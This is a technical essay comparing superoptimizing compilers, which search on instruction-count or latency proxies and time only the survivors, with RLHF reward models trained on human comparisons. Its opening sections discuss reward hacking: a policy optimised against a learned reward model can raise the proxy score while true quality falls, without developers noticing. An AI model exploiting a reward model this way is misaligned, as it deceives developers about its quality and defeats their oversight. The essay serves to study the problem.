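# Searching on a cheap proxy and checking the true objective last: superoptimizing compilers and learned reward models

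## Cheap scores, costly measurements and the question they raise

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions, the basic operations a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers, shifting the bits of a word or fetching a value from memory. Most compilers also try to make the result fast, mainly by applying fixed rewrite rules. A superoptimizer instead generates huge numbers of instruction sequences and searches for the best one that computes the same result as the original. STOKE, a superoptimizer for the x86-64 processors in most desktop computers and servers, can score between 100,000 and a million candidate sequences a second at its peak. Timing a candidate takes much longer. A short sequence finishes almost instantly, but its running time varies with whatever else the processor is doing, so a reliable timing requires many runs. If, for illustration, each candidate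 took a tenth of a second to time, 9,000 could be timed in fifteen minutes, while 450 million could be scored in the same period at half a million a second.

So the search uses a score that is quick to compute, such as the number of instructions, and measures running time only for the few candidates left at the end. Training a language model on human preferences works similarly. People can judge far fewer answers than training requires, so a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model trains against those predictions. In both cases, the search may find a result that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective, and it is not obvious that anyone would notice.

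### The two-stage procedure

The *true objective* is the quantity one wants to improve. For code it is latency, the time a piece of code takes to run, as measured on a machine. For a language model it is considered human judgement of the answers. A *proxy* is any cheaper score that stands in for the true objective during the search. Instruction count is a proxy that nobody had to fit to anything. A *surrogate* is a proxy that someone has learned from a limited number of true measurements. With these words the procedure is short:

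1. Choose a proxy, a large number N of candidates to score and a much smaller number k to measure.
2. Generate N candidates, score each one with the proxy and keep the k best. These are the *survivors*.
3. Measure the true objective on every survivor.
4. Re-rank the survivors by that measurement and return the best.

The true objective has no influence before step 3. A candidate just below the cut gets no measurement, however fast it would have run.

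Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, give the small example of ((x << 31) >> 31) + 1, where x is a signed 32-bit number. The left shift moves the lowest bit to the top and discards the rest, the right shift copies that bit into all 32 places (which gives 0 or −1), and the addition turns the result into 1 or 0. Together, these steps isolate the lowest bit and flip it. The expression ~x & 1, which inverts every bit and keeps only the lowest, gives the same result in two instructions instead of three. In this case, there is little reason to doubt that the shorter code is also faster.

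Fixed rules find many such rewrites, but whether a rule helps depends on the surrounding code. Replacing (−a) + (−b) with −(a + b) saves an operation if −a and −b aren't used elsewhere. Lopes and Regehr show a function that also stores both negated values. The widely used compiler LLVM still applies the rule there, which raises the number of arithmetic operations from three to four. A superoptimizer that scores the whole sequence would give the rewrite a worse score because of the extra operation.

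### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Answer quality has no simple measure like a program's instruction count, so the proxy has to be a surrogate model. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

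*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early template. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The reward-model dataset held 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked 4 to 9 answers to a prompt at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Training recipes have since grown, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, with RLHF as one component alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A standard reward model still learns from comparisons in the same way.

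The link from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j at

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. Training adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

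−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z),

averaged over all comparisons. A pair that the model ranks correctly by one point costs 0.31, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point costs 1.31.

These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The arbitrary zero point will matter when we describe how much improvement a reward model "promised".

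Reward models also match human preferences only loosely, even on ordinary answers. In a test that split the contractors into groups, the InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% of those of the held-out group. The contractors agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases, so a model probably could not have done much better. Repeating a run averages out the noise in a program's measured running time, but asking more people the same question does not settle a real disagreement between them.

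### Optimising against it, and measuring how far

A policy is the language model being optimised, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. There are two common ways to increase the reward its answers receive.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts. Best-of-n leaves the parameters unchanged. It draws n answers from the starting policy, scores them all and returns the top one. This is step 2 of the procedure above, keeping only one answer, with step 3 left out, so the user receives an answer that was never measured on the true objective.

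The usual gauge of how far either method has moved the policy is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimised policy π,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and natural logarithms give it in nats. For example, if a policy gives only answers from a set that had a total probability of 1 in 400 under π₀, and keeps their original proportions, its divergence is log 400, or about 6 nats.

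Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets how heavily moving away from the starting point is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added such a penalty to limit over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026.

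For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each answer by its rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. If no two answers tie and each is very improbable, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is then the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

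For n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it gives about 10 nats, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about four.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. That condition will often hold for long free-form answers but generally not for one-word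 answers.

KL divergence is also an imperfect gauge because its values are much less comparable between methods than within one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. They also point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

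### What it would mean to go far without anyone noticing

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The slogan doesn't specify how much optimisation it takes for a measure to fail, or how bad the result is.

A sharper version of the question starts from the set-up in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The developer never observes the true reward r directly, but fits a surrogate r̂ to M pairwise comparisons and optimises a policy against r̂ within a KL budget K. The sharper version adds a small number of *audits*, true measurements used only to check the surrogate. The developer can read r̂ for every answer but learns about r only through the audits. Can the optimised policy's true reward be much lower than the developer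 believes while the audits show nothing wrong?

Aouad and colleagues also supply a rough sense of what counts as far. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy can never exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is here the spread of true rewards across possible responses and p the fraction of responses that any one prompt makes relevant. More divergence helps only up to about the logarithm of the amount of data. Take M = 300,000, the size of their largest dataset, and suppose that p is one in a thousand. The data term is then about 6.4 nats, slightly more than best-of-1,000 spends. Beyond that point, further pressure can raise the proxy score but not the ceiling on true reward. The exact number deserves little weight, since the model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, and a comparison therefore carries no information about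 answers outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise, and p is only a crude allowance for that.

"Much worse than the developer believes" can still have at least three meanings, and papers on reward hacking do not all use the same one.

A *loss* occurs when optimisation leaves the true score below its starting value. The equivalent in compilers is a program that has a better proxy score than the original but runs slower. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking similarly, as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with high proxy reward while degrading the true reward. But a loss is a stricter condition than over-optimisation. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true score rose and then fell, and a policy can still be better than the starting one after the score has begun to fall.

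Or the true score may be lower than the proxy predicted, which we can call a *shortfall*. Gao and colleagues track this as the gap between proxy reward and gold reward (the score that stands in for the true objective in an experiment), after putting the two on a common scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) bases its definition on the same idea, but a single case that the proxy greatly overestimates is enough to meet it, so nearly any learned reward model would qualify.

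A shortfall need not harm the policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so best-of-n under that proxy causes no systematic decline. Recentring the scores would remove the constant. A proxy that doubles every true reward also ranks perfectly, but it predicts twice the true gain, and recentring would not correct that. Such errors instead harm the developer's decisions, for instance about whether the policy is good enough to release.

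Finally, the average can look fine even when a few outputs are very bad. If 999 answers in 1,000 improve by one point and the remaining one gets worse by 50, the average gain is still about 0.95 points. Similarly, a fast code sequence may return wrong results on a handful of inputs. Some superoptimizers rule this out with an automated proof of equivalence, but nobody has such a proof for a language model's answers.

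These rare failures are hard to detect even when people look for them. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors flag individual answers for violent content, harmful advice, denigration of a protected class and several other faults. Most of those faults were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models, so it could not tell from the counts whether optimisation had made them more or less common.

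## How superoptimizers search first and measure last

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes the original superoptimizer, a program that reads a short piece of Motorola 68020 machine code and looks for the shortest equivalent. It generates every sequence of one instruction from a chosen list, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stops at the first sequence that computes the same function as the input code. Because it tries shorter sequences first, the first match is always a shortest one, and the program doesn't rank candidates by a separate speed score.

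Massalin's opening example is the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time produced nine instructions for it, and clever programmers could manage with six. The superoptimizer found four, with no comparison and no jump. They work through the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records that an addition or subtraction has overflowed:

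1. Add x to itself, which pushes its sign bit into the carry flag.
2. Subtract a second register, and the carry, from that same second register. This leaves −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register, which sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry. The result is −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive x.

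The number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, and finding a 12-instruction program took several hours. The search never measures how fast a program runs. In terms of the two-stage procedure, it keeps one survivor and stops before step 3. Massalin guarantees only that the resulting program is as small as possible, but says it also does very well on speed.

An appendix to the same paper gives an example in which the shortest program may not be the fastest. The usual way to compute an absolute value takes three instructions, which test the number, jump ahead if it is positive, and otherwise negate it. Massalin also lists a five-instruction version with no jump, which might be faster on processors where jumps are slow. The search could find this version only because Massalin had excluded conditional jumps from the allowed instructions. Otherwise, it would have stopped at length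 three.

Thirty years later, Souper still tried smaller replacements first. Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, built it for LLVM's intermediate representation, the largely processor-independent form in which the compiler does much of its rewriting. For each fragment of code, Souper first looks for a replacement with no new instructions (a constant, or one of the fragment's own inputs), then for one with a single instruction, and so on. The benefit of a rewrite is the reduction in cost, which is measured by counting instructions, sometimes with a higher weight for slow ones such as division. "Doing better than this has proved difficult," Sasnauskas and colleagues write. The intermediate representation leaves much of the translation to later stages, so it is hard to predict from it what the processor will run. LLVM also has unwritten conventions that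 favour some forms of code over others. One of Souper's rewrites replaced a two-instruction test of a number's lowest bit with a single instruction, which LLVM's own optimiser would have turned back into two.

When Souper runs automatically inside the compiler, nobody times its rewrites individually. Sasnauskas and colleagues used it this way to compile Clang, LLVM's front end for C and C++, and allowed it only to replace variables with constants, which should almost always help. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. They did not know why, and earlier versions of Souper had produced speedups. They found the slowdown by timing the finished compiler, because the instruction count had not revealed it.

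In Souper's other use, engineers select from the results after the search. The team extracted 15,846 distinct code fragments from the Windows kernel, and Souper found a more efficient replacement for 935 of them. Microsoft's compiler already made many of these replacements. From the rest, the team chose 40 that would apply often, generalised them by hand and built them into the compiler.

### How STOKE moves through the space of programs

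Enumerating every possible program quickly becomes impractical for a modern processor. The x86-64 instruction set has nearly 400 opcodes (kinds of operation), some with as many as ten variants, while Massalin's longest searches were limited to 10 to 15 opcodes. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2013) gave up on covering the whole space. Their system, STOKE, makes a random edit to its current program, decides whether to keep the edit based on the change in a cost function, and repeats until time runs out.

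For an original program T, the *target*, and a candidate R, the *rewrite*, the cost is

c(R) = eq(R) + perf(R).

The first term measures how far R's results differ from T's, and is zero when they agree. The second estimates how long R takes to run. STOKE has four kinds of edit:

- *Operand* (half of all edits): change one of the registers or constants that an instruction works on.
- *Opcode* (about 16%): change the operation but keep the operands, for example an addition into a subtraction.
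- *Swap* (about 16%): exchange two instructions.
- *Instruction* (about 16%): replace a whole instruction with a random one, or leave its slot empty.

Every program has 50 slots, and emptying slots is how a program gets shorter. Each edit is as likely as the edit that would undo it, which keeps the acceptance rule simple. The rule comes from a standard method called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits programs with probability proportional to e^(−β·c), so that cheap programs turn up most often. An edit from R to R* then survives with probability

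min( 1, e^(−β·(c(R*) − c(R))) ).

STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost. With β at 0.1, the value Schkufza and colleagues used, it accepts a rise of one point 90% of the time, a rise of ten points 37% of the time and a rise of 50 points less than 1% of the time. Without these uphill steps, the search would stick at the first program that no single edit improves. (The paper's preprint prints the exponent with a ratio of the two costs in place of their difference, and gives the speed term a sign that would reward slower code. The forms here are the ones that follow from the paper's own definitions.)

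Timing the program after every edit would be far too slow, so STOKE looks up an average latency for each instruction and adds them:

H(R) = the sum of the average latencies of R's instructions,
perf(R) = H(R) − H(T).

H(T) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which edits STOKE accepts. The sum is a little more precise than an instruction count because it gives more weight to a multiplication than to an addition. It still treats instructions as if they ran one after another, whereas a modern processor overlaps independent instructions. When Schkufza and colleagues plotted the sum against real running times, the two agreed well except for programs with unusually high or low overlap.

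An early version of STOKE started from unoptimised code and reliably matched the output of a good compiler, but it rarely matched expert code because the best programs often used a different algorithm. To reach one by small edits, the search would have had to build the new algorithm alongside the old one, with the objective getting worse throughout, and then delete the old one. The team therefore split the search into two phases. The *synthesis* phase starts from random instructions and minimises eq alone, in the hope of finding correct programs unrelated to the target. The *optimisation* phase starts from those programs and the target itself, and minimises both terms. Each phase ran for 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 machines.

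STOKE measures real running time only after the search. It times every rewrite whose final cost is within 20% of the lowest and returns the fastest, so the number timed varies from search to search. For example, if the cost is just the latency sum and the lowest sum is 50, STOKE times every rewrite with a sum of 60 or less.

The paper's main example is a routine for Montgomery multiplication, an operation on very large numbers used in cryptography. The code from gcc, a standard compiler, split the central 128-bit multiplication into four smaller ones and then combined the results. STOKE found a version that used a single hardware instruction for that multiplication. This version had 11 instructions, was 16 lines shorter than gcc's, and ran 1.6 times as fast. It was also slightly faster than the handwritten code in the OpenSSL library.

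### Tests in place of proofs

The eq term is a second proxy. The user needs a program that gives the right result on every possible input, but the eq term only measures results on test inputs. STOKE has a *validator* that can prove a program correct on every input, but the search uses tests because the validator handles well under 100 candidates a second, while STOKE can run nearly 500,000 tests a second. By default, STOKE generates 32 random inputs, runs the candidate on them and counts the bits in which its results differ from the target's, with extra penalties for crashes and for reading undefined values.

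Besides being fast, the bit count guides the search. A proof attempt returns only yes or no, so a long run of failures gives a random walk no guidance, whereas a falling bit count shows that part of the program is already right. Schkufza and colleagues strengthened this signal by adding only a small fixed penalty when a correct value appears in the wrong register. On the Montgomery routine, the search found a correct program with this more lenient count, but did barely better than pure random search over the same period with the strict one.

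STOKE also saves time by drawing the random number for its acceptance rule before running the tests. With a draw of 0.5, for example, the cost can rise by at most 0.69/0.1, or about seven points. Once the tests push the cost past that limit, STOKE can drop the candidate without running the rest. This almost tripled the number of edits it could try per second during synthesis.

A candidate that passes every test goes to the validator, which translates the candidate and the original program into logical formulas over strings of bits. An automated solver then looks for a starting machine state from which the two programs would produce different results. If no such state exists, the programs are equivalent. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds this *counterexample* to the tests. The rewrite that had scored zero errors now has a positive error score, and so does any other program with the same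 fault. Schkufza and colleagues report that a handful of failed proofs is enough to make the tests a good predictor of what the validator will accept.

Souper uses a more systematic version of this loop. It first queries the solver for a program that is right on a limited set of inputs, then uses a second query to check that program on all inputs. If the check fails, Souper adds constraints to the first query and repeats the process. Massalin had found the same difference in speed in 1987. An exact logical comparison could handle about 40 programs a second, which limited searches to programs of three instructions, while quick tests could handle 50,000 a second. So few wrong programs passed the tests that Massalin dropped the exact comparison and inspected the results by hand, and had yet to find an incorrect one.

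STOKE requires a proof at the end partly because its search treats correctness as one term in a sum, so a program can make up for wrong answers by being faster. Schkufza and colleagues mention a function that rounds its input up to the next power of two. A program that always returns zero differs from it in one bit per test, or 32 bits over the default 32 tests. If that program also cut the latency sum by more than 32, its total would be lower than the correct program's. Such trades help during the search, because the route to a better program may lead through wrong ones, but a user has no use for a fast wrong answer. STOKE can therefore return a rewrite only if its correctness term, eq, is zero, and establishing that for a program that has passed every test takes a proof.

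STOKE's validator covers only code without loops. It assumes that programs refer to the stack (the memory a function uses for its temporary values) only by fixed distances from the stack pointer, so its guarantee doesn't cover programs that reach that memory in some other way. It also treats 64-bit multiplication and division as arbitrary operations, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This simplification is safer because anything proved for an arbitrary operation also holds for the real ones, though the validator can reject a correct rewrite that depends on a fact of arithmetic.

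Sasnauskas and colleagues saw such conditions fail in practice. C and C++ leave the results of some operations undefined, such as adding two signed numbers whose sum is too large to store, and an optimiser may assume that these cases never arise. Some programs rely on them anyway and happen to work with ordinary compilers. Souper readily used this freedom to find more efficient code, and several programs in the SPEC benchmark suite misbehaved until the team stopped it from doing so. Its proofs could still be valid in such cases, because the new code matched the old wherever the language defined a result. On another occasion, Souper broke a program because the solver returned a wrong answer.

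### Sorting, where the tests can be complete

Short sorting routines allow a cleaner experiment because a modest number of tests can prove them correct. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) studies *sorting kernels*, short programs without jumps that sort a fixed number of values. Its kernels contain no constants and can only compare and move values, so they treat 7, 8 and 9 exactly as they treat 1, 2 and 3. A kernel that sorts every order of n distinct numbers therefore sorts any input of length n. Checking every order takes 6 tests for three values, 24 for four and 120 for five.

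Testing only some of the input orders can let wrong kernels through. Ullrich and Hack looked for a kernel for four values using constraint solvers, programs that fill in unknowns (here, the kernel's instructions) to satisfy a list of conditions. With all 24 orders as conditions, none of the solvers they tried found a kernel. With only a subset of the orders, one solver produced a kernel in 23 minutes, but that kernel and every other one it returned before the time limit were wrong.

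Massalin had the opposite experience with tests, partly because the signum search used more than 2,000 test inputs. The size of the search space also matters. The shortest correct kernel for four values has 20 instructions, and Ullrich and Hack estimate that there are about 10^40 programs of that length. Suppose, for illustration, that a trillion of them sort correctly. Even if the tests let through only one wrong program in 10^28, a trillion wrong ones would pass, and a program picked at random from those that passed would be wrong half the time. With slightly weaker tests, most of the programs that passed would be wrong, even though the tests had rejected nearly everything.

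A search can start with few tests if it checks any program that passes them more fully and adds the counterexamples it finds to the tests. Ullrich and Hack found a correct kernel for sorting three values in 25 minutes by adding failed orders one at a time, compared with 44 minutes when they tested all six orders from the start. The search took 97 minutes when the counterexamples could contain arbitrary numbers instead of just 1, 2 and 3. None of these variants succeeded with four values.

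AlphaDev-S also searches for sorting routines, and it follows the two-stage procedure more literally than any other system here. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, built it at DeepMind as a point of comparison for AlphaDev, their main system, which used reinforcement learning. AlphaDev-S keeps AlphaDev's programming environment but replaces the learning with a random search in the manner of STOKE. Its cost is

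c = correctness + α × length,

where length is the number of instructions and α sets the balance between the terms. The correctness term runs each candidate on a complete set of test sequences and looks at how many items end up in the wrong place. Of three versions, the square root of that number worked best. Under a square root, going from 100 misplaced items to 99 lowers the cost by 0.05, while fixing the last one lowers it by a full point, so nearly correct programs have the most to gain from becoming correct.

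When the tests are complete, they establish correctness, so the search needs a proxy only for running time. Timing every edit was again infeasible, so AlphaDev-S used program length alone as that proxy. At the end, Mankowitz and colleagues benchmarked every correct program it had generated, whatever its length, and kept the fastest. They applied no cutoff like STOKE's 20% band.

For each speed reading, the team's benchmarking service ran a routine on 10,000 random inputs and counted processor cycles. It took many such readings on several machines and used the fifth percentile, the value that only one reading in twenty falls below. An average would have been a poor choice because most disturbances, such as another process interrupting the run, can only make a program look slower than it is.

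In the worst case, AlphaDev-S explored 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev, which judged speed with a learned latency predictor, explored 12 million. When it started from a good existing routine, AlphaDev-S matched AlphaDev at sorting exactly three, four or five values. Routines that accept inputs of varying length need branches, which make program length a poorer guide to latency. For these routines, AlphaDev-S benchmarked every correct program it found, but its search never generated one as fast as AlphaDev's.

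Searching from scratch was harder still. AlphaDev-S then missed the shortest fixed-length routines and found no correct program for inputs of varying length. Ullrich and Hack found that the original STOKE similarly failed to build a correct kernel for even three values.

### What superoptimizers search on in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have better search methods and wider coverage, but they still use estimates to guide the search. *HieraSynth* (Lu and Bodík, 2025) returns to exhaustive search, this time for RISC-V vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. It splits the instruction set into smaller and smaller groups and discards a whole region of the search space when a solver proves that the region contains no valid program. It can handle sets of up to about 700 instructions and programs of seven or eight instructions. In many cases it proves that no other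 program scores better under a cost model, such as an approximate cycle count. Any error in the cost model carries over into the proof of optimality.

Souper is still used as a research platform. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Souper's cost function as an estimate of processor cycles, which fits the weighted instruction counts of 2017. Compiling a standard benchmark suite with Souper took about 37 hours, largely because the solver has to check so many candidates for correctness. To reduce that number, Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which candidates will fail, and discarded those before running the solver. The network uses 20 features of the code, such as how many operations the old and new versions share. Combined with an earlier filter, it cut compilation time by 51%. The network is a surrogate for the solver, but its errors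 do limited harm. Each valid candidate it discards loses the user one improvement, but the solver still rejects any invalid candidates that remain.

*Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) proposes keeping a superoptimizer's proofs without its search through candidate programs. Its method calls a solver, within a time limit, to prove facts about the existing code, such as that a safety check can never fail, so the compiler may remove it.

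For numerical code, the search uses two estimates, speed and accuracy. Herbie, a superoptimizer for formulas in floating-point arithmetic (the rounded decimals of ordinary computing), typically searches thousands or tens of thousands of versions of a formula, scores each on both estimates, and keeps those with the best trade-offs. Regehr, Briles and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning*, use the same estimates to suggest which new mathematical functions would be most worth an expert's time to write. With expert versions of the suggested functions, some formulas ran up to 2.2 times as fast at the same accuracy. The team also built a prototype that inserts the functions into compiled map-projection software. Some projections became up to 5% faster and also more accurate, while others became modestly slower but much more accurate.

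Mirage works on whole graphs of operations on large arrays of numbers, the main workload of AI systems. Its designers built it for graphics processors, and Comblik, Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 910B3, in *How Well Does Graph Superoptimization Transfer?*. The adapted search determines how to divide the arrays and how many parallel programs to launch, but it doesn't explicitly model the fast on-chip memory or how the chip's 40 cores share the work.

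The port also reverses the usual roles of tests and proofs. STOKE uses tests in place of proofs during the search because tests are faster there, but this can differ on another machine. The port's formal verifier applies a fixed list of algebraic rules and is fast, though it can miss an equivalence that no rule covers. Testing, which runs a simplified version of each candidate on selected inputs and compares the results, was too slow on the host computer to use on every candidate. Comblik and colleagues therefore made proof the default inside the search.

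Results on the chip varied widely. One combined operation took 87% less time than the reference code, but a language model had written that reference. Compared with handwritten code for multiplying matrices, the superoptimizer's version took about 40% less time at the three smaller sizes. For matrices 8,192 numbers wide, it took 544 microseconds, while the handwritten code took 239. At twice that width, it took almost three times as long as the handwritten code. At 8,192, the superoptimizer's version launched 64 parallel programs, more than the 40 cores can run at once, so some had to wait. But it also launched 64 at half that width, where it was faster than the handwritten code. Launching the same number as the handwritten code did not remove the slowdown on large matrices. Comblik and colleagues attribute that slowdown to the lack of a fuller model of how the chip schedules its work.

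## When instruction count stops predicting speed, and what measuring the survivors repairs

AlphaDev-S used program length alone to guide its search, so its designers needed to know how well length predicts latency. Mankowitz and colleagues had it generate correct sorting programs of various lengths, timed them, and computed the Pearson correlation between length and latency for each task. A correlation of 1 means that latency rises linearly with length, 0 means that there is no linear trend, and −1 means that latency falls linearly with length. The "Sort 3" task sorts exactly three values without branches, while "VarSort3" sorts up to three and needs branches to handle the different input sizes.

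| Routine | Correlation of length with latency | Approximate range of latencies plotted |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 1.00 | 8,800 to 10,000 |
| Sort 4 | 1.00 | 12,000 to 15,000 |
| Sort 5 | 0.98 | 17,000 to 18,500 |
| Sort 6 | 0.99 | 20,000 to 26,000 |
| Sort 7 | 0.98 | 27,000 to 32,000 |
| VarSort3 | 0.65 | 10,000 to 10,150 |
| VarSort4 | −0.02 | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| VarSort5 | −0.68 | 12,500 to 14,500 |

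For the branchless routines, length predicts speed almost perfectly. The VarSort3 figure is uncertain. Its p-value of 0.059 is consistent with a sample of only about nine programs, and their latencies differed by at most about 1.5%, so a bad choice would have added little running time. VarSort4 is the worrying case, because the slowest program took more than twice as long as the fastest and length did not help tell them apart. For VarSort5, longer programs tended to be faster, and the trend is too strong to attribute to chance (p = 0.00003).

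That trend probably holds only for VarSort5 programs like those on the plot, which have roughly 70 to 90 instructions and all come from a search for short programs. There is no reason to expect a 500-instruction version to be even faster.

### Why a shorter program can be slower

A program's length is the number of instructions in its text, but its latency depends on which of them run, how long each takes and how many can run at once.

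Four additions that each need one processor cycle take four cycles in total if each uses the result of the one before, but only one cycle if they are independent and the processor has four adders free. Both versions have the same instruction count and the same score under STOKE's sum of average latencies. Differences of this kind caused the outliers in STOKE's latency estimates. Schkufza and colleagues judged the sum good enough for their own benchmarks, but expected some programs to need a fuller model of the processor.

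Instructions also differ in how long they take to run. In a further test, Mankowitz and colleagues gave AlphaDev a problem from a programming competition and compared its program with a correct human solution. AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions to the human's 13, but its latency was 12% lower (75,973 against 86,056, with confidence intervals far apart) because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. STOKE's sum of latencies could in principle reflect this gain, which a plain instruction count misses.

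Branches weaken the link between instruction count and speed in two further ways. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow before the branch is resolved. If the prediction is wrong, it has to discard that work, which can lose as much time as many ordinary instructions take. A program with branches also runs only some of its instructions on any one input, so code can add to the program's length without adding to its running time.

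The second effect can even reverse the ranking. Sorting routines are often built from compare-and-swap steps, which put two values in order and take four instructions each. Suppose a routine for up to four values has separate sorters for two, three and four values, with one, three and five steps. That makes nine steps, or 36 instructions, not counting branches. Sorting four values runs 20 of them. A shorter routine could keep the two-value sorter but sort four values by reusing the three-value sorter and then inserting the fourth value with three more steps. It has only seven steps, or 28 instructions, but sorting four values now runs 24 of them.

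Reuse doesn't have to slow a program down. AlphaDev's VarSort4 also sorts the first three values before placing the fourth, but it takes advantage of their order, and it had lower latency than the human benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the lost correlation to branching in general and don't separate the two effects. Another of their results suggests that branches can slow a program down a lot. For VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers in Google's data format, AlphaDev found a version without branches that was about three times as fast as the human version, though only slightly shorter (27 instructions against 31).

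### Equal length, unequal speed

Programs of the same length can run at quite different speeds, even without branches. Ullrich and Hack enumerated every shortest kernel for sorting three values, treating mirror-image variants as one. All 5,602 kernels have 11 instructions, so a search on instruction count cannot choose among them. When Ullrich and Hack timed them all on random inputs, the benchmark took 5.8 ms with the fastest kernel and 10.9 ms with the slowest.

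The range makes the typical difference look larger than it is. When Ullrich and Hack ranked other people's routines against the kernels, AlphaDev's, at 6.7 ms, came 1,494th, and one that took 8.0 ms came 5,569th. So fewer than 50 kernels were slower than 8 ms, and a kernel picked at random would probably take about 6.9 ms. The fastest kernel, found by timing them all, takes about 16% less time than that.

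Part of the difference comes from the mix of instructions. The fastest kernel has three comparisons, two plain moves and six conditional moves, which copy a value only if an earlier comparison came out a certain way. The slowest has three comparisons, no plain moves and eight conditional moves. Modern processors do almost no work for a plain move between registers, because they relabel the register instead of copying its contents. The slowest kernel in effect replaces two of these plain moves with conditional moves, which take more work. But the mix doesn't explain all of the difference, because AlphaDev's kernel has the same mix as the fastest one and still took 0.9 ms longer.

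The order of the instructions and their dependencies on one another must account for much of the rest. Ullrich and Hack give a cleaner example with kernels that use minimum and maximum instructions instead of conditional moves. Their best kernel for sorting four values has 15 instructions, the same as the standard sorting network, but the kernel took 7.00 ms and the network 8.12 ms. Analysis with a processor simulator showed that the dependencies in the faster code allow more instructions to run in parallel.

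These results seem to conflict with the correlation of 1.00 for Sort 3 in the AlphaDev data, since length should not predict latency almost perfectly if kernels of equal length differ this much. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that AlphaDev-S makes small edits to one starting program, so the programs in its sample may have shared most of their structure. The two teams also measured time differently. A near-perfect correlation in one sample of programs doesn't guarantee that the proxy can separate the best candidates in another.

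For four values, more than 2.2 million kernels of 20 instructions remained, too many to time, even after a pruning rule that may have removed some of the shortest solutions. Ullrich and Hack therefore added a second proxy, a score that counts 1 for a plain move, 2 for a comparison and 4 for a conditional move. The kernels scored 55, 58, 61, 64, 67 or 70, and replacing one plain move with a conditional move would add the three points between one score and the next. After checking on the three-value kernels that the score picks out good programs, they timed 2,000 kernels that scored 55 and 2,000 that scored 58. Times ranged from 9.4 to 12.1 ms, and AlphaDev's kernel took 10.4 ms.

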